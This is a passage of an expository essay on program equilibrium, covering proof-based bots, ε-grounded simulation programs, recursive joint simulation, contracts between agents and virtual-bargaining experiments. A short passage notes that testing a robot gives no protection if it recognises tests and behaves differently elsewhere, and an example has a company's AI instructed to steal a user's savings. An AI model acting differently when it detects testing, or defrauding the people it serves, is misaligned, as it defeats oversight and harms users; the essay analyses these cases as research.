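CupodBot(k), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is a more trusting program, but two copies of it defect against each other. It defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it never exploits a program that cooperates. When two copies meet, a short proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem they do. The table shows the payoffs on the ramps for large $k$, with the row program's payoff first.

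| | DupocBot | CupodBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all four opponents. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider replacing policies like CupodBot's with ones like DupocBot's. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other and then sign a "cooperative affidavit", a written prediction that both will cooperate. The affidavit imposes no penalties, but it works because each organisation's policy is to cooperate once it knows the other will.

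Their paper left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question with a symmetry argument. Their formal system represents the two actions as 0 and 1 without specifying which is which, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because no opponent can exploit it, so for every $k$ it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

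They also found a mistake in the earlier paper, which illustrates how unreliable intuition is here. The program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. But a proof that the program defects would also prove this conditional, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the program would defect. This makes its defection self-fulfilling, and for large $k$ it defects against everyone.

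To avoid such slips, Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The formalisation covers all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself, and settles 69. The other nine depend on the unsolved question of whether, when a search for proofs of up to $k$ symbols fails, a proof of about the same length can show that it fails.

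The problem matters for PrudentBot, which Bárász and colleagues designed because FairBot sweeps for a robot that always sweeps, although it could earn 3 by leaving the snow. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An opponent like DupocBot defects against that program only because its own proof search fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that the search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a version of PrudentBot with limited searches exists. Two copies of it cooperate if the proof of failure fits within the limit, and otherwise they defect.

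### When programs know less about each other

Complete access to an opponent's code is a strong assumption. Duclaux and colleagues relax it by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing. They prove that reading helps only if it can reveal a deviation. If each company can make its robot do anything without changing what the other robot sees, and the companies choose their programs without randomising, the only possible outcomes are equilibria of the base game. Testing a robot on a known list of situations, for example, gives no protection if it can recognise the tests and behave differently elsewhere.

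Their experiments used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and several that run their opponent. Each program's payoff was 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and -1 for cooperating alone. The researchers blurred each program's view of its opponent so that similar programs were hard to tell apart. They measured similarity by either the programs' behavior or the structure of their code. *Transparency* is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the view removes, from 0% (nothing revealed) to 100% (opponent identified). A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with given a clear view. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

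| Probability a program required | Similarity by behaviour | Similarity by code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation. Below it, none did, and most ended in mutual defection. Transparency made cooperation possible, but mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

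The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved problem, namely that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit. When the proofs were assumed to fit, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but it no longer began at a single threshold.

Many modern systems consist of adjustable numbers, with no readable program to prove things about. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies two players that each adjust one number to raise their own payoff. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number, and with the other player's number multiplied by a factor $\gamma$. If both robots on the ramps start by sweeping half the time and A raises its number slightly, A's probability of sweeping rises by a small amount $\delta$ and B's rises by $\gamma\delta$. A loses $\delta$ from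 its own extra sweeping and gains $2\gamma\delta$ from B's, so A benefits overall if $\gamma$ is above one half. In that case, selfish learning moves the robots towards cooperation, at least at first.

Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Networks that began with a strong response reached high payoffs for both players, but those that began with none did not reliably learn to respond.

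## Programs that cooperate by running each other

A robot can test another robot's program by running a copy of it, even if nobody can prove what the program will do. The obvious approach is to run a copy of the opponent's program and do whatever the copy does. This works if only one company uses it. If A publishes such a program first, B earns 2 by submitting a robot that sweeps and 1 by submitting one that doesn't, so B's robot sweeps.

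If both companies use it, neither robot ever acts. A's robot runs B's program, which starts by running A's program, which starts by running B's, and so on. Each copy waits for the next one to finish, and there is no last copy. DupocBot seemed to face the same regress, but Löb's theorem provides a way out for proofs that isn't available for these simulations, which go on forever.

### Ending the chain at random

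In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld solved this problem by adding one line that makes the program cooperate with a small probability, ε (epsilon), without looking at its opponent. He named the program the ε-grounded FairBot.

```
ε-grounded FairBot, given the opponent's program:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program against this one
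        do whatever it does
```

Suppose both companies submit this program with ε = 0.05. A's robot usually runs B's program, which usually runs A's, but each run has a 5% chance of sweeping straight away. Eventually one does, the run that started it copies it, and so on up to the real robot, which also sweeps. B's robot goes through its own chain, usually of a different length, and sweeps too.

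A robot that never sweeps gains little from this. Its opponent sweeps with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection, so on average the defector earns

$$3\varepsilon + 1(1-\varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon.$$

Cooperating earns 2, so as long as ε is at most one half, a robot gains nothing by defecting or by sweeping only some of the time. A robot that sweeps with probability $s$ earns $1 + 2\varepsilon + s(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is then never more than 2. Two copies of the program are therefore a program equilibrium.

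A lower ε gives defectors less but makes the chain longer. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the average length is 1/ε, counting the robot's own run.

| ε | Average runs per robot | A robot that never sweeps earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |

Some chains are much longer than average. With ε = 0.05, about one in a hundred takes more than 90 runs, which matters if the robots have a deadline.

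Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here each robot simulates the earlier rounds and plays only the last one for real. Other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way.

The ε-grounded program responds only to the other program's behaviour, so it doesn't matter what comments that program contains, what language it is written in, or whether it is a neural network. The ε-grounded program can also cooperate with proof-based programs, as Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview with him, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Suppose A's robot runs the ε-grounded program, and B's robot sweeps if it can prove "if I sweep, my opponent sweeps". This is easy to prove, because A's robot either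 sweeps anyway or copies B's robot. So both robots sweep.

Like FairBot, the program sweeps for a robot that always sweeps. Oesterheld isn't sure how bad this is. B's company might choose at random between a robot that always sweeps and one that sweeps only for opponents that would sweep for the first robot. A program that exploited the first would then lose out against the second. To exploit only the truly unconditional robots, a program would need to know what its opponent would do if the program didn't sweep. This is hard to learn by simulation, because the opponent responds to the whole program and not just to its action.

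### Three or more robots

With three robots, each has to simulate the other two. If each simulation starts two new ones with probability 0.95 and none with probability ε = 0.05, it starts 1.9 on average, so the tree of simulations tends to grow faster than its branches end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the probability of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

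A robot could run just one of the other robots, chosen at random. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a robot can answer any defection by defecting against everyone. It fails when the robot has to punish the right player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 by taking 3 from one and giving it to the other. If player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

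Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shorter versions of the list: one without the first number, one without the first two, and so on. A copy with a shorter list has a lower count, so all the copies stop at the same point. If the count is three, for example, the program sees three earlier rounds of play before it acts, so it can tell who defected first.

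The programs are in effect playing a repeated game in which only the last round counts, and they can use the threats that sustain cooperation in repeated games. The resulting folk theorem applies to any payoffs that give each player more than its threat point and that the players can reach, with coordinated randomness if necessary.

The computation is manageable only if the programs store their results. Otherwise, the number of runs multiplies at every level, and the expected running time is infinite for small ε even though the process ends with probability 1. Most of those runs are duplicates. With three robots and ε = 0.05, there are on average 19 earlier rounds with three different simulations each, for a total of 57.

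The programs also have to share the list of random numbers and the value of ε. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says that programs with slightly different values of ε still finish, but they no longer match a repeated game exactly. The programs must also punish any program that uses private random numbers, because the others can't predict the resulting actions.

Without a shared list, programs can't reach some outcomes. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three share fairly, each gets 10. A pirate can instead try to run off with 14, which leaves those who shared with nothing. The only other option is to hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a thief, but two together can enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9 after fees.

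Suppose pirate 1 uses private random numbers to run off three quarters of the time. The other two run independent simulations, and each detects this at most three quarters of the time. Both therefore hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75 pieces. If they respond by running off themselves, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, which is also more than it would get by sharing. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that relies only on running the others can sustain fair sharing in this game without shared randomness.

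The snowy ramps don't have this problem. A robot's payoff there is 1, minus 1 if it sweeps, plus 2 if the other robot sweeps, so the effect of one robot's action never depends on what the other does. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that works without a shared list, for any number of players. It covers the payoffs that players can reach by acting independently, as long as each gets more than its threat point.

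### Not knowing which encounter is real

A single device could also run the simulation for everyone. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two agents who watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. One simulation does not help, because robots that have just watched it know they are real and their choice can no longer influence the other robot. Both therefore leave the snow where it is.

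The simulated robots can also watch a simulation before they act, as can the robots in that simulation, and so on. At each level, the device runs another simulation with probability $p$ and otherwise makes the robots act immediately. A robot that has to act can't tell whether it is real. Suppose each robot sweeps unless it has seen a defection in a simulation. With probability $1-p$ the robot is real, and leaving the snow earns 3. With probability $p$ it is simulated, and the real robots will see the defection and also leave the snow, which earns 1. Defecting therefore earns $3 - 2p$ on average, the same as against a robot that could detect the intention to defect with probability $p$. Sweeping is at least as good if $p$ is one half or more. With a 1% chance of stopping at each level, defecting earns only 1.02 on average. This calculation assumes that simulated robots care only about the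 real payoff.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which another round follows with probability $p$. It therefore has the same wide range of equilibria, for any number of players. Some are unfair, such as one in which a player might have to accept the other's defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. The researchers expect players to use the device only if they all gain from it, since each player must hand over its decision to an agent that the device can simulate.

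A known limit on the number of simulations is more damaging. If the device can run at most three, robots that have watched three know they are real and leave the snow. Robots that have watched two can work this out, so they know sweeping won't affect what the robots above them do, and they leave the snow too. The same reasoning applies at each level down to the first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a larger limit doesn't help if the robots know what it is, although some other games allow cooperation over a fixed number of rounds.

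The device needs someone trustworthy to run it, so it is an institution with an operator. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let the players run it jointly. The programs that share a random list achieve roughly the same thing without a device, but each has to do the computing itself.

Agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real encounter. This is easy if two donors each submit a program that sees only a list of past donations and returns an amount. It is much harder if the programs have to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, because the simulation then has to include a convincing copy of the bank's systems. Similarly, a simulation for a delivery robot would have to reproduce its physical surroundings convincingly, including details such as snow.

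### What it costs to run another agent

Two agents cannot both simulate each other in full. If A runs B's program from start to finish, A takes more steps than B, because it also has to start the simulation and act on the result. If B does the same to A, B takes more steps than A, which is a contradiction. A also needs memory for everything B stores as well as its own notes, so it can't hold a complete copy of an agent that uses as much memory as A has.

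The ε-grounded program avoids the contradiction because A's robot runs a copy of B's program with fresh random numbers, rather than reproducing B's actual run. The copy's chain of runs is always one shorter than A's. A gets a sample of how B's program behaves, which may differ from what B does this time if the program makes random choices.

A program can save most of this work if it recognises its opponent. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, could detect that two ε-grounded programs have met. A short proof shows that every possible chain of simulations between them ends in cooperation, so the compiler could output "cooperate" without running the chain.

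Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, discounts each program's payoff according to its running time. A program that takes $t$ steps has its payoff multiplied by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1, and a program that never finishes gets a payoff of zero. If $\delta$ is $1 - 10^{-12}$, the value he suggests for current technology, a billion steps reduce the payoff by about 0.1%.

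His equilibrium programs compare texts, as CliqueBot does, and carry out the agreed action if they match. If the texts don't match, each program runs its opponent to find out what it does, then chooses the action that hurts it most. The simulation takes a lot of computation, but the threat of it deters both players from deviating, and neither has to run one as long as both comply.

Some equilibria disappear if computation reduces an agent's payoff even slightly. Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows one in which A always sweeps, B sweeps half the time, and A gets a payoff of 1, exactly its threat point. With any such reduction, A does better by leaving the snow at once without reading B's program. An institution of this kind therefore has to give every agent enough above its threat point to offset the reduction.

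Less computation is needed if only one player has to simulate the other. Cooper and colleagues describe a trust game in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or keeps all $6. Player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1's program runs it twice and sends the $3 only if it returns $4 both times.

The second run is necessary because player 2 might cheat at random. With only one run, player 2 could keep everything a quarter of the time and average $2.25 instead of $2, because player 1 would still send the money three quarters of the time. With two runs, player 1 sends the money only 9/16 of the time, so player 2 averages $1.69.

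In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) charge a player a fee to simulate another player. In their example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, she loses everything and the company gets $150,000. Without a way to check, she keeps her money in the bank.

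Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a simulation that shows exactly what it will do. If she always tested it, the company would never tell it to steal, so she would be wasting her money. But if she never tested it, the company would always tell it to steal. In the equilibrium between these extremes, she tests the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without a test, while the company tells it to steal 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. But there are still equilibria in which the company usually tells the AI to steal and Alice walks away without testing it.

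A cheaper test makes the company more honest, but Alice doesn't use it more often. When the test costs $1,000, she still tests the AI five times out of six, and the company tells it to steal only 1% of the time. Above $20,000, the test isn't worth buying and she walks away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation can benefit both players whenever the only obstacle is that one can't trust the other. In other games it can do harm:

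- **Loss of privacy.** Two founders would each earn 100 from a joint business, and one of them protects her share with a password. If her partner can cheaply simulate her choice of password, he can steal the money. She expects this and refuses to start the business, so both lose.
- **Loss of bargaining power.** At the bridge, suppose A always runs B's program and drives on only if B is going to wait. B's company can then submit a robot that always drives on, whatever the priority rule requires. B earns 2 every time and A earns 1. Simulating can therefore hurt the simulator even when it is free.

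As with CliqueBot, all of this assumes that the program being tested is the one that will actually act.

### Proofs or simulations?

Critch argues that agents do not need to run each other, because written arguments take far less computation than nested simulations. An argument can refer to another agent's reasoning without repeating it, so it does not grow with each level of nesting.

Payor's Lemma gives an especially short example. Let each robot sweep if it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both robots sweep, both sweep". Suppose there is a proof that both sweep. A conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so the robots can also prove the statement, and both sweep. This reasoning proves the statement. Both robots can find that proof, so both sweep. The argument takes six lines in formal logic and, unlike the one for DupocBot, needs no sentence that refers to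 itself.

The computation needed for such a proof doesn't depend on ε, whereas the ε-grounded program needs more runs the smaller ε is. But a short proof requires a program that is easy to reason about. Cooper and colleagues object that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent that is a large neural network. Running the network is routine by comparison. If one run takes a second, an average chain at ε = 0.05 takes 20 seconds, provided the robots can also simulate the network's inputs.

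In Filan's interview with Oesterheld, both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons for their beliefs about each other. They hope that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, but Filan says he doesn't know whether it does. If it doesn't, the ease of a formal proof is little evidence about agents that can only make well-founded guesses.

The choice between proof and simulation therefore depends on which part of the robot makes the decision. A company could let a neural network steer its robot while a short, readable program decides whether to sweep. Other robots could then prove things about that decision without understanding the network, as long as the network couldn't override the program. If the network itself decides whether to sweep, simulation is more practical.

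## A negotiation that happens only inside the agents

The programs in the last two sections can follow almost any rule, but their owners have to choose the rule first. Suppose two delivery companies could save money by combining their routes, but no published rule covers their case. People would negotiate, and robots that cannot exchange messages can still work out how a negotiation between them would end, then act as if it had taken place.

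### Deferring to an algorithm

The forum reply that suggested an adjudicating algorithm for the dining philosophers describes the basic procedure. Its example is a function called harsanyi(X, Y), presumably named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, which takes two programs as inputs and returns instructions for each.

1. Each program inspects the other's code and verifies that the other will obey the function's verdict, whatever it turns out to be.
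2. Each program runs the function separately.
3. Each carries out its own part without reconsidering.

The verification has to come before the verdict, just as the companies on the snowy ramps had to submit their programs before the coin toss. A program that read the verdict first could reject any result that was unfavorable to its side. The function must be an obvious choice for both sides, but its verdict may be one that neither expected.

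An adjudicator can also deal with situations that a list of promises would miss. Two companies that combine their routes for a year will have many small opportunities to cheat, and no agreement of the form "if you do this, I will do that" can anticipate them all. Another suggestion from the forum is that both sides follow the advice a trusted, neutral person would give. They would only need to predict this advice, without consulting the person, and it would rule out each new trick as it came up. Two strangers who share a religion could choose its founder. But both sides would have to predict the same advice, and people who share a founder often disagree about what he would have wanted.

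### Small contracts between large agents

Two agents cannot both simulate each other in full, so an adjudicator that needs a complete model of each is infeasible. In a later version of the proposal, the adjudicator is much smaller than the agents and is called a *contract*. A contract is a computation that both agents give some influence over their actions before they know what its instructions will be.

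A neural network steers each robot, while a short program decides whether it sweeps. If both robots use the same program, that program becomes a contract. Laws and social norms work similarly. They govern only a narrow part of anyone's behaviour, but do so in the same way for many people.

A contract can be a simple rule or an agent. A contract that is an agent can take into account that its verdict will influence what both robots do. It then compares the 2 that each robot earns if both sweep with the 1 that each earns if neither does, which neither robot could act on alone.

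The forum post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* is about bargains between parties that never interact, and a comment on it explains how an agent should choose a contract. The agent should judge the contract by the agent's own values but not by the specific consequences of signing, which are usually unknown until everyone has signed. The contract's policy can depend on who signs, so each potential signatory has some influence over it.

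A critic in the original discussion asked how anyone could know that a huge, messy agent would follow the contract rather than laugh at those who wasted resources on it. Parties that interact can check what the other side has signed, or inspect the program it has sent to act on its behalf, but parties that never interact can do neither.

The proposer replied that a small computation gives the same result no matter who runs it or why, just as 23 + 17 is always 40. A large agent therefore can't change the contract, but it can still ignore it, which was the critic's worry.

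The proposer also argued that a signatory only has to follow the contract, and that the contract should determine who else is following it. The contract does not need detailed information about any signatory to do this. It might only have to estimate how many agents of a certain kind would sign, as with a pledge that binds nobody until enough people have joined.

This moves the question without answering it. Suppose the contract for the ramps is "sweep if the other robot obeys this contract". The copy inside A's robot needs evidence about B's robot, and it has no better view of B's robot than A does. If it wrongly guesses that B's robot will obey, A sweeps for nothing.

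A contract does reduce how much A has to verify, because A only has to confirm that the contract controls B's brushes and that the rest of B's software can't override it. The critic's objection is much weaker if A can inspect that connection, but it still holds if the agents can never inspect each other. The comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* similarly acknowledges that choosing one policy for many situations makes good use of existing coordination but doesn't help to establish it in the first place.

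### AliceBot and BobBot

A 2024 forum post shows what a full negotiation might look like. Alice and Bob each write a program to act for them in a game with too many possible joint plans to examine one by one. The programs, AliceBot and BobBot, can read each other's code but cannot send messages.

AliceBot therefore simulates a negotiation. It runs a copy of each program as a negotiator, gives both copies the relevant information and lets them exchange messages.

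1. Alice's negotiator offers to bargain over a set of joint plans. It also lists the conditions that the real AliceBot will check before it does its part.
2. Bob's negotiator can end the talks or reply with conditions of its own. It names three: AliceBot has given it all the relevant information, AliceBot will keep its side of the deal, and the deal is fair by a standard that Bob chose.
3. The negotiators agree on a joint commitment that applies only if everyone's conditions hold.
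4. The real AliceBot and BobBot check those conditions. All of them hold, so both programs carry out the deal.

The programs nearly fail to coordinate, because Bob designed BobBot to look first at an imaginary negotiation that AliceBot ignores. The copy of AliceBot in that negotiation detects this and stops with an error message instead of making promises that the real AliceBot won't keep. BobBot then falls back on a verification tool that builds a model of AliceBot and traces which results affect its behaviour. The tool finds the negotiation that AliceBot acts on, and BobBot takes part in that one.

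The lack of communication also limits how much computation the procedure can use. Suppose AliceBot can examine 10 million joint plans and BobBot 4 million. If they could talk, they could divide the work and examine 14 million between them. Without messages, each has to reach the result alone, so the procedure can examine only 4 million, the weaker program's limit. In general, if the programs can examine $A$ and $B$ plans, the procedure can examine $\min(A,B)$ instead of $A+B$.

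Alice and Bob also have different ideas of fairness. If they were splitting $100, Alice's standard would give each of them $50, while Bob's would give Alice only $48. Alice designed the procedure so that nobody gains by insisting on a standard that favours them. It limits Bob to the amount he would let Alice have, then takes a further two cents from each of them to give both a reason to move towards a common standard. Each ends up with $47.98, and $4.04 is wasted. If Bob's standard had allowed Alice $50, he would have received $50 too.

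Alice would be two cents better off if she accepted Bob's $48. Her refusal discourages a skewed standard only because her program doesn't reconsider when the time comes. Bob could write an equally rigid program that rejects any deal giving him less than $52, and then both would get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, warns that the ability to make credible commitments could worsen conflict by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands.

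Only the last step of the example rests on a proof. Once both programs have computed the same deal, the results based on Löb's theorem show how each can make its compliance depend on the other's, provided that short enough proofs exist and the deal gives each side at least its threat point.

The example assumes the earlier steps, namely that BobBot's tool succeeds in modelling AliceBot, that Alice has found shortcuts through the enormous set of plans, and that her procedure leaves nobody with a reason to add unfair conditions. The outcome depends mostly on these assumptions. The recovery in particular depends on Alice having made AliceBot easy to analyse, and on only one of the two programs switching. If AliceBot had the same fallback as BobBot, each might switch to the other's negotiation, and they would again be in different negotiations.

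Programs that estimate each other's behaviour instead of simulating it exactly can also fail to discover that their predictions are wrong. Suppose Alice decides against making a commitment because she predicts that Bob would react badly, when he would have reciprocated. Because she never makes the commitment, she never sees how he would respond, and the two can keep missing the same deal indefinitely.

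### Leverage between games that may never happen

A program can also use one game to influence how its opponent behaves in another. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a machine. If Alice puts $100 into hers, $200 comes out of Bob's, and vice versa. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because both gain $100 if both pay, but each is better off keeping the money whatever the other does.

They then play an ultimatum game for $1,000. One of them, chosen by a coin toss, proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Alice can let Bob have $500 if he paid at the machines and $300 if he didn't. Bob would lose $200 in the second game by keeping his $100 in the first, so he pays. Alice has *leverage*, because she controls something that Bob wants and can make it depend on what he does.

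Open-source programs can do the same even if only one of the games ever takes place. Alice and Bob submit their programs, and then a coin flip decides which game they play. On heads, the programs play at the machines without being able to read each other's code. On tails, they divide the $1,000 and can read each other's code, so each can work out what the other would have done on heads. Alice's program always pays on heads. On tails, it lets Bob's program have $500 if that program would have paid, and otherwise demands $700, leaving Bob $300.

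| Bob's program at the machines | Bob on heads | Bob on tails | Bob's average | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | $100 | $500 | $300 | $300 |
| Keeps the money | $200 | $300 | $250 | $300 |

Alice does equally well whether she pays or keeps the money, because the extra $200 she has on tails makes up for the $200 she misses on heads. Bob loses $50 on average by keeping the money, so his program pays at the machines even though nobody there can see its code.

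Alice loses her leverage over Bob if the game at the machines is much more likely than the other one. Suppose it happens with probability $p$. Bob gains $100p$ on average by keeping his money. The most Alice can take from him in return is his \$500 on tails, which costs him $500(1-p)$ on average. She can therefore deter him only if $p$ is at most five sixths.

The threat also has to be believable. If Bob's program makes the proposal and offers $500 when it owes $700, Alice's program must reject the offer, even though she then gets nothing. A program can be written to do that, but the calculation assumes that Bob's program will respond by offering $700. If it doesn't, Alice has paid $100 at the machines and gets nothing back. She would be safe only with collateral, something of Bob's worth at least $100 to her that she could take if he failed to pay.

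The source of the AliceBot example suggests linking many such procedures in a network, where each agreement narrows the plans that the agents consider in the next. Two robots might first agree never to block the bridge, then agree on who sweeps which ramp, and only then discuss sharing parcels. A program could refuse to discuss parcels with a robot that hasn't accepted the bridge rule, or offer better terms to one that sweeps.

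The most basic agreements should offer several alternatives. When a web browser sets up a secure connection, it sends the server a list of encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. Robots could similarly publish lists of acceptable bridge rules. They should also avoid circular requirements about what to discuss first. If A won't discuss ramps before parcels and B won't discuss parcels before ramps, neither discussion starts.

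How a program penalises unfair terms should also depend on the stakes. Wasting 4% of a sum of money is tolerable, but refusing a peace agreement 4% of the time could mean war. For such agreements, the author would accept unfair terms and try to recover the loss in later negotiations over money or other replaceable goods. The network is a design sketch, without a proof that programs built by different people would arrive at compatible networks.

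### What people would have agreed

People may already coordinate in a similar way. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that people choose what they would agree to do if they could bargain openly. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of related theories, notes that people sometimes picture what the other person would say, but often behave as if they had negotiated without imagining the conversation.

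In the theory, a bargain is *feasible* if neither player can exploit the other, which means gaining by breaking the bargain at the other's expense. The players choose the feasible bargain with the highest product of gains,

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B),$$

where $u$ is a player's payoff from the bargain and $d$ is the payoff without one. The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Suppose one option pays the players 10 and 1, another pays 5 each, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. The products are 10 and 25, so the players choose the equal split although its total is lower.

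Virtual bargaining doesn't get the ramps swept. "Both sweep" isn't feasible, because either robot could gain at the other's expense by leaving the snow. To find a case where their theory and the Nash equilibrium differ, Misyak and Chater added a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, creating the Boobytrap game. Setting a boobytrap is like cooperating, except that it lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and severely punishes a defector. The game is the same for both players, so the table gives only one player's payoff.

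| Player's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner sets a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| **Defects** | 40 | 20 | -100 |
| **Sets a trap** | 29 | 9 | 29 |

A player always earns 1 more by cooperating than by setting a trap, so no Nash equilibrium includes traps. Without them the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection. But "both set traps" is a feasible bargain. A player who breaks it by cooperating gains 1 without hurting the other player, while defecting leads to a heavy loss for the defector.

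The players can do better still by setting traps only some of the time. If a player sets a trap with probability $b$ and otherwise cooperates, a defector earns $40(1-b) - 100b$ on average. Once $b$ reaches 1/14, or about 7%, defecting earns no more than the 30 from cooperating. At that rate, both players average almost 30.

Misyak and Chater tested this with 18 students at the University of Warwick, who received £5 plus up to £7 depending on their payoff in one randomly chosen game. The students first played 80 games that each offered only two of the three actions, and then ten games with all three. Their partners were anonymous and changed every time, and the buttons had no labels such as "defect".

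| Situation | Cooperated | Defected | Set a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma | 7.5% | 92.5% | not available |
| Could defect; partner could set a trap | 86.1% | 13.9% | not available |
| Could set a trap; partner could defect | 67.5% | not available | 32.5% |
| All three actions available to both | 69.4% | 8.9% | 21.7% |

In the full game, no pair reached the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection. Experience explains only part of this. Defection fell from 23% to 7% over the two-action games with traps, but it was already below 25% the first time students played one, compared with 72% in their first ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

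The low rate of defection is not in itself evidence of virtual bargaining, because selfish players also had good reason to cooperate. Defecting in the full game would have earned about 8 points on average against opponents who behaved like these students, while cooperating would have earned about 28. Only the traps need explaining, and setting one gave up only 1 point out of 30, in a game worth a few pounds at most. The students also set traps three times as often as was needed to deter defection.

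Misyak and Chater discuss two other explanations. One is that the students enjoyed seeing a defector lose 100. If so, they should set traps even when a coin toss chooses the partner's action. Nobody can bargain with a coin, so virtual bargaining predicts fewer traps in that case.

Alternatively, the students may have made mistakes, with small losses more common than large ones. Players who err this way always cooperate more often than they set traps, because cooperating earns them more. If the trap were weakened to leave a defector with 25, players would have to set it at least two thirds of the time to deter defection, so virtual bargaining predicts more traps than cooperation. Misyak and Chater proposed both tests but left them for later experiments. The existing data are therefore evidence against the Nash equilibrium, but they don't show that the students bargained in their heads.

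Another rival theory is *team reasoning*, in which players ask "what should we do?" and then do their part. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, illustrate it with a game in which both players get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone chooses High, but standard game theory can't explain why, since both choosing Low is also an equilibrium. Concern for the other player doesn't explain it either, because the two players' payoffs are always the same. Team reasoning does, because both choosing High is clearly best for the team.

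Team reasoning fits the Warwick results less well. If a team wants the highest total payoff, its members should cooperate in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the students nearly always defected. They should also never set traps, which only lower the total. The theory could still be right if the students thought as a team in some games and not in others, but that difference would need an explanation.

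*The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2021) extends virtual bargaining to interactions with several steps. Players now judge each bargain by the worse of two outcomes: the other player keeps it, or the other player breaks it for the greatest gain. The paper's example is two farmers who help with each other's harvest, but the snowy ramps example also fits.

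Suppose the robots need the ramps for ten mornings, and each would earn 10 in total if neither swept. If each agrees to sweep every morning until the other stops, and both keep the agreement, each earns 20. A selfish partner does best by skipping only the last morning, which leaves the other robot with 18. Since that is more than 10, the bargain is acceptable even in the worse case.

A bargain in which A sweeps for the first five mornings and B for the last five would give each robot 15 if both kept it. But after A's five mornings, B could refuse to sweep and leave A with 5, so A would reject the bargain. The theory allows cooperation over a known number of rounds, which the usual reasoning backwards from the last round rules out. But it replaces the standard idea of rationality, and a company that accepts only the standard idea would still program its robot to skip the last morning.

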